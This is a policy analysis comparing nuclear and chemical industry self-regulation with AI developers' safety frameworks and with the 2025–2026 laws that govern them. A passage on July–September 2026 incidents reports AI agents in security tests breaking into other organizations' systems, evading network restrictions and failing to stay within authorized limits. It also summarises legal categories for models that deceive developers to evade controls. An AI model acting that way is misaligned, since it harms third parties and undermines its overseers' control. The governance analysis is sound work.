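In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third were borrowed from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site,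 and one or two more writing and reviewing their findings. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or just under $1 million per reactor, which let it match industry salaries.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president privately shows the grades to the chief executives of all the utilities. Any chief executive whose company has a 4 must explain the problem on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO keeps the grades secret from the public but tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

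Poor grades also cost money. The plant owners jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures them against damage to their sites. Its staff can see the grades, and it charges top-rated sites lower premiums. An owner that left INPO, which none had ever done, would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere.

INPO built this influence gradually. It began inspections a few years after its founding. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research organization. It gained more authority after a review by senior executives.

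Its power became clear at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from 1984 on, including employees asleep on the job. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little, INPO inspected again and sent increasingly critical letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's ability to embarrass the executives through peer pressure worked together with the NRC's legal power to close their plant.

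### Rees's explanation

Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that self-regulation transformed nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. By the industry's own account, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterward, utility executives saw that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin them all, and they organized against what Rees calls a "mutual internal threat".

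The utilities also had a financial reason to watch one another. The blogger Jack Devanney points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, required every plant's owner to help pay the victims of a catastrophic accident at any other plant.

Rees calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation". INPO spelled out what a responsible plant manager or operator should do, and people in those jobs came to judge themselves and their colleagues by those standards. An executive whose bad grade was read out in front of his peers had failed by standards he shared. Besides conscience, Rees stresses that the industry had few companies, that regulation limited competition among them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish anyone who ignored INPO.

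The Deepwater Horizon commission reports that nuclear plants became more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was also tightening its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements of the time and to the regulation and enforcement that followed the accident.

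INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. NEI Nuclear Notes (2010), the blog of the industry's trade association, calls this a near-miss. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized INPO and the NRC for not inspecting plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

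Electric utilities have done much worse when no regulator backed up their promises. They opposed federal rules on coal ash, the toxic residue of burning coal, and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the EPA held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors and belonged to INPO, so it worked under a demanding voluntary system for its reactors and a weak one for its ash. The dangers differed too, but the contrast makes it hard to credit INPO's success to the good character of utility executives.

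### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' trust in the chemical industry had already been declining, and by 1990 only 14 percent viewed it favorably, down from 30 percent in 1980. In polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

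The program had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Its pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the program's first decade.

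*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1996. The program grew from 130 member companies in 1990 to 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so they divided each release by the amount that federal law treats as an emergency if it spills. For arsenic that amount is 1 pound, and for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score:

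10 ÷ 1 + 5,000 ÷ 5,000 = 11

King and Lenox then compared each plant's score with the score they would expect for a plant of its size making similar products, and combined the results for each company.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. They had also tended to pollute more to begin with, which fits the authors' suspicion that some companies joined to disguise their poor performance. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the decade, but after 1990 the pace picked up only among non-members. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the industry's progress came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

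The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. But this test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

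In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized the study's data on changes in plant output. They also tried to account for companies choosing whether to join, by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict membership. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but the pressure doesn't directly affect its plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana then falls, membership is a plausible cause.

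The study found no reduction in pollution from joining the program among 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting that figure by 6 percent a year, so joining would have cancelled more than a year of progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants.

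Accidents may be an exception. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed someone or hospitalized at least three people. Other economists count their work among the studies in which self-regulation helped. A company has more reason to prevent an explosion at its own plant than a slow release of pollution, because much more of the damage falls on the company.

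Responsible Care became stricter in 2005, when it began requiring members to have outsiders certify their compliance instead of judging it themselves. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies may have missed a small benefit. An auditor can confirm that a company follows the required procedures without learning whether it pollutes less.

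Responsible Care's text grew stricter while members' pollution showed no benefit. AI developers have done almost the reverse. Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but kept the safeguards it had already built. This is probably because the chemical codes demanded so little that companies had no need to weaken them. A promise to stop training a model is much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

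### Applying the conditions to AI developers

| Voluntary rule | How members compete | Who can punish a laggard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation limits before 1957 | Hardly at all | Nobody directly | Limits fell |
| INPO | Little at first, later on price in many states | Other utilities, the insurer, the NRC | Oversight became stricter and safety improved |
| Responsible Care | On price and products | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Rules became stricter, but pollution fell no faster |
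| AI safety frameworks | On capability and speed | Mostly customers, staff and public opinion | Companies weakened most of the commitments they changed |

The radiation committee managed without enforcement because its members had little reason to cheat. INPO's members had more reason to, but they faced penalties. Chemical companies had a reason to cheat and faced almost no penalty. AI developers are in a similar position to the chemical companies, and they also race each other. Because AI developers have a reason to cheat and also face little penalty, these cases can't show which of the two did more damage to the AI commitments.

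The small number of leading AI developers favors self-regulation. INPO had to get 26 utilities to comply, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. In a small group, each company has more to gain from protecting the industry's reputation and can more easily notice when another cheats.

It is less clear whether AI developers share the damage from one another's mistakes. A disaster at one developer might lead to restrictions on all of them, as the utilities feared after Three Mile Island. It might also send that developer's customers to a rival with a better reputation for safety. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, could benefit from the comparison, unlike a chemical company in 1990, because the public barely told chemical companies apart. AI developers also have no arrangement like Price-Anderson that would make each of them pay for another's catastrophe.

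Their main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The founders asked it to support safety research, identify good practices and share knowledge, but gave it no power to inspect or penalize members. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. INPO similarly circulates lessons from its inspections, but the Forum has no inspections or grades. The members do not make public what they say to each other about a company with weak safeguards.

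OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to peer inspection in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. But they tested models that were already on the market, and neither company could make the other fix anything. An INPO team includes engineers from other utilities who examine a plant's equipment, training and management. AI developers would probably hesitate to let a rival's engineers look that closely at an unreleased model. Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, similarly warned that oil companies might not want inspections by an INPO of their own to reveal their trade secrets. Antitrust law is another obstacle because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

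AI developers' competitor clauses also work in the opposite way from INPO when one company is careless. When a utility received a poor grade, other utilities pressed it to improve and sometimes lent it staff. OpenAI's clause may instead let OpenAI lower its own safeguards. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's much better safeguard is closer to INPO's approach, but Anthropic decides when the promise applies.

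No insurer is known to do for AI developers what Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited does for reactor operators. Such an insurer would need access to test results that developers now largely keep private, enough experience of AI accidents to set premiums, and customers who could not easily operate without cover.

A credible threat of regulation may matter most to whether voluntary rules tighten. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King concludes that effective programs need impartial checks and draw on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. The NRC could license, inspect and close every plant that INPO graded. A body of AI developers would need a regulator with comparable knowledge and power behind it. The few laws that now cover safety frameworks are too new to show whether they can provide that backing.

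AI developers differ from the utilities most in that they compete on speed. INPO survived competition on price, and went on inspecting and grading plants after many states opened electricity generation to competition in the late 1990s. But a utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost only the income from those months, because its competitors were still selling the same product when it reopened. An AI developer that stops for a few months might find its product obsolete, so it would need much more assurance that its rivals would stop too.

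## Do law and public pressure harden AI thresholds?

Laws in California, the European Union, New York and Illinois now impose duties tied to the safety frameworks that AI developers began publishing voluntarily. These laws make it riskier for a developer to ignore its framework but do much less to stop it from rewriting the framework, because all four let developers set their own capability thresholds.

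### What a revision triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. A company must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year if it trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in more than $500 million the year before. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act does not define a material modification, so the company first judges whether an edit counts.

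SB 53 lets a company change its safety framework and explain the change up to 30 days later. Suppose a framework promises to withhold any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, and the company has just trained such a model. If the company releases it anyway, it has broken its own framework and California can fine it. But if the company changes "withhold" to "release with safeguards" on March 1 and releases the model on March 2, it has followed the framework in force and has until March 31 to explain the change. SB 53 would also require it to publish a summary of the model's risk assessment on the day of release, but the public would not get the chance to object beforehand that it gets when the NRC proposes a rule.

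The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations do. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Zhu explains that signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed. They must also send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

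New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it closely tracks SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version is weaker than earlier ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it drops the third-party audits required in earlier drafts and sets lower fines than the original proposal. Legislators also postponed the law, which would have taken effect in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives January 2027 as the new enforcement date.

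The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) restored the audit. It repeats California's framework duties almost word for word and also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and its pay may not depend on what it finds. It can see unredacted documents, though the company may require auditors to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement unique among the three state laws.

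| | California | European Union | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| After a revision | New text and a justification within 30 days | A changelog, and a copy to the AI Office within five business days | Closely modeled on California | New text and a justification within 30 days |
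| Outside checks | None required | Outside testing of some models | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the Illinois act, an auditor checks whether a company followed its framework but does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. If a company deletes a promise in March, an auditor who reads only the current text in December will find nothing to report. Zhu warns that such an auditor "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". An auditor could avoid this by comparing versions, and the act gives auditors access to whatever they reasonably need.

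### Who sets the line, and who can object

The numbers in these laws mostly determine which companies and harms the laws cover. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The law requires each company to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose such a risk. A comparable radiation law would require each power plant operator to set its own dose limit, publish it and follow it until the operator changed it.

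The EU's Code requires more detail. Every signatory must examine four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must define measurable levels of each risk and explain which they consider acceptable. They still choose the levels, although the AI Office can question the choice.

People outside the companies have few ways to contest a change. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Illinois also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, and the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* states that private citizens gain no right to sue. In Europe, firms that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can send it formal warnings.

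New York has gone furthest toward creating a regulator. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. State agencies must usually publish proposed rules and take comments, so outsiders may be able to influence what the office requires of frameworks. They would still have no say when a company revised its own framework.

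SB 53 gives more protection to employees who work on safety risks by barring companies from punishing them for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting system and give anyone who files a report monthly updates on their response. But once the board has deleted a promise, employees still have no violation to report unless the change itself creates a serious danger.

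The American fines are small for companies of this size. Take a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue:

- California: $1 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.002 percent, or about ten minutes of revenue
- European Union: 3 percent × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the lowest that SB 53 covers, the maximum fine of $1 million equals about 18 hours of revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a state lawsuit would also damage the company's reputation. But a $1 million fine would not deter a company that expected to gain months on its rivals. Illinois can impose up to $3 million for each violation after the first, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. The European maximum is large enough to change such a decision, but it applies to breaches of the AI Act, and a company that departs from its own framework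 has not necessarily breached the Act.

A penalty for breaking promises can also discourage companies from making them. Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework under SB 53. A company that promises to pause training fairly clearly breaks that promise if it continues, but a promise to "strongly consider" pausing gives the attorney general almost nothing to enforce. Company lawyers will probably prefer the second wording, which SB 53 allows.

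### Frameworks written for the law

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary framework" and addresses California's SB 53 in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It issued the first version of the compliance framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. By July 24, 2026, it had revised that document three times.

| Date | Changes to thresholds in the compliance framework |
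|---|---|
| March 2, 2026 | New risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk, with early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| June 8, 2026 | A revised threshold for automated AI research, and another for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| July 24, 2026 | The AI research threshold revised again to match version 3.4 of the voluntary policy |

Legal status evidently did not make these thresholds hard to change. Anthropic changed the weapons threshold in a document written for regulators one day before it released Claude Mythos 5, a model to which the threshold mattered. The edit may have been made only to match the May revision of the company's voluntary policy.

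Anthropic does more than SB 53 requires in one respect, by promising a changelog as well as a justification within 30 days. But Zhu found that it had withdrawn the three earlier versions of its framework from the site that hosted them, so readers have no official text to check the changelog against. SB 53 requires a company to publish the modified framework, but not to keep the old one available.

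Legal minimums may also lead companies to weaken stricter voluntary promises. When Microsoft cut its framework reviews from twice a year to once, it attributed the new schedule to "regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a yearly review, but neither forbids more frequent ones.

xAI's unexplained revision of June 2026 raises a harder question. The general test that replaced its numerical condition for release asks whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable, in language that resembles the EU Code. The revision made 44 material changes, including additions, when SB 53 had been in force for six months. Whether xAI owed the public a justification depends on whether the law covers it and whether the changes were material to the framework as a whole, and Zhu does not accuse it of a violation. Even so, California's attorney general would have good reason to ask.

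### Before and after SB 53

Zhu compares revisions made before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, with later ones. In the later revisions, developers weakened a slightly smaller share of the commitments they changed, but they identified fewer of the changes in their own accounts.

| | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakenings among changed commitments, new ones excluded | 113 of 144 (78%), in six revisions | 117 of 162 (72%), in six revisions |
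| Material changes left unidentified, strict standard | 92 of 153 (60%), in three revisions | 160 of 239 (67%), in five revisions |
| The same, lenient standard | 35 of 153 (23%) | 83 of 239 (35%) |

For judging the effect of a law, the number of revisions matters more than the number of changes, and there are only twelve revisions. The people who write a revision make all its changes together, often for the same reason, so 60 changes in one document are much weaker evidence than 60 independent decisions would be. The share of weakenings varied from 25 to 100 percent among the six earlier revisions and from 38 to 93 percent among the six later ones.

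Removing a single document erases most of either difference. Without Meta's version 2, the later share of weakenings rises to 106 of 138, or 77 percent, almost the same as the earlier share. Without Anthropic's first revision, the earlier share of unidentified changes rises to 48 of 74, or 65 percent, close to the later 67 percent.

The two groups also contain different companies. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later one. Among the three developers in both groups, the weakening share rose from 82 to 93 percent at Anthropic and from 59 to 71 percent at xAI, but fell from more than 70 percent to 38 percent at Google DeepMind. If SB 53 affected all three, it affected them differently.

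The dividing date is uncertain too. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so developers had three months to prepare. xAI issued a revision on December 30, two days before the law took effect. Zhu's split puts it in the earlier group, although xAI may have written it to comply with the law. The EU's Code had already appeared in the summer of 2025. Over the same period, models became more capable and competition intensified, and either change could have affected what developers were willing to promise.

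A better study would compare developers that SB 53 covers with similar ones that it does not. Few such pairs exist, because nearly all leading developers operate in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that similar laws in three large states form a de facto national standard, which would leave even fewer American companies for comparison.

SB 53 gave developers little reason to weaken fewer commitments, since it lets them weaken any commitment they are willing to justify. It also did not make their accounts of the changes more complete. Zhu suggests this is because a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. Among the eight revisions with an account, accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified, and the length of the account mattered less.

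Two written accounts of Anthropic's version 3.1 did not identify two of its five material changes, while a copy with every edit marked showed all five. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require a list of each material change and its direction. This would help readers notice when a company weakens its policy, and might shame some companies out of doing so, but it would not give anyone the power to refuse the change.

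### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in their security tests had entered other organizations' computer systems without authorization. METR investigated the OpenAI case and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's cases involved three organizations.

Under SB 53, these events may not have counted as "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to California within 15 days. The act recognizes four kinds:

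- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

An intrusion that injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion would fit the first three poorly. The fourth might apply if agents had deceived the company testing them, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. The state could still act if a developer had promised in its framework to contain its agents but failed to. Much therefore depends on the framework's wording, even when a law enforces it.

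The companies responded within weeks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI suspended more work on its most capable models after another agent got around its network restrictions. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported that month.

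Some of the pressure came from inside the industry, including a letter from employees. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

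| Response | Kind of change | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training and testing | Temporary act | The company that paused |
| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Temporary act | OpenAI |
| Employees' letter | Pressure, with no duty attached | Nobody needs to |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Promise outside the published frameworks | The company that made it |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Any company that signed |

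None of these responses was a legal duty or a revision of a published framework, although OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, which could lead to a revised framework. The newest voluntary frameworks in Zhu's collection date from early July, before the incidents became public, so they cannot show how developers changed their rules afterward.

The incidents led to the pauses but not to the state laws, which legislators were already worried enough about AI to pass before any agents had escaped their tests. California had acted the year before, and New York had finished its law in March. In Illinois, SB 315 passed with support from both parties, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and, six days later on May 27, by 110 to none in the House.

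California's SB 53 gives companies a way to make their pledges firmer. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote its promise about embedded evaluators into the framework it publishes under the act, the state could fine it for denying the evaluators access. The company could avoid the fine by deleting the promise first, but it would have to publish a justification. A promise in an essay or an interview carries less legal risk, although SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that sincerely changed its mind would probably be safe.

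The White House accord and the Illinois law both involve an outside auditor. Illinois can fine a company that never hires one, but the accord's signatories face no legal penalty. President Trump described the accord as morally binding.

### October to December 2026

Developers kept control over when restraint began and ended. OpenAI had said it would resume the suspended work once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which it would judge for itself. Anthropic's policy allowed its training delay in November but did not require it. These decisions slowed the companies' work, so they are evidence of real caution. They are less informative about the rules, because the companies could also choose when to resume.

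Federal officials took more interest in AI companies but did not settle what developers would have to do. The Federal Trade Commission had confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating leading AI companies, and Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure. On October 4, President Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The next day, New York's city council heard warnings from people who worked or had recently worked for AI developers. In California, SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, so a city there could not follow such a hearing with its own law on the subject.

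Of the three states, only California could penalize a developer in 2026, because New York's law and the first Illinois duties begin on January 1, 2027. Outsiders have trouble following California's enforcement, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of these reports with the companies' names removed, and its attorney general must do the same for reports from employees, so readers may not be able to tell which developer broke its framework.

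The federal government could undo much of this. In December 2025, Trump issued an order to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The order did not deter Illinois legislators either. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can preempt one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

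A national law could be at least as strict as state laws. Congress could adopt California's duties as a minimum and let states go further, or it could set modest duties and forbid states to add to them. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. But companies have reason to prefer one set of rules to several, so their support for federal regulation does not show how strict they want it to be. Illinois has prepared for a weak federal law that does not override state laws. It will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules include equally demanding audits.

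State laws grew stricter quickly, which supports the view that the rules have begun to harden. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The highest fine rose from $1 million to $3 million for repeated violations, and Illinois added the audit that New York had dropped. New York's office can write further rules without a new statute. Under these laws, a developer can no longer abolish its framework, as it could when having one was voluntary, and it will find it harder to hide a violation.

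The opposite reading, that law and public pressure have not hardened the thresholds, rests more on what the frameworks contain. The companies ended the 2026 pauses, or could end them, when they chose, as they had with their earlier promises. Anthropic changed the thresholds in its compliance document three times in about seven months. Microsoft cited legal obligations when it made its reviews less frequent. A company can satisfy all three state laws by writing a vague framework and following it.

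On the evidence so far, the law has hardened the duty to publish a framework and follow it, but developers can still move the thresholds almost as easily as before. Public pressure made developers more cautious for a time, and it may yet change their written rules. The pledges on embedded evaluators are a good test of whether it can. If they appear in published frameworks and remain in force after the release of a model that the evaluators criticize, public pressure will have produced a rule that developers kept when it was inconvenient.
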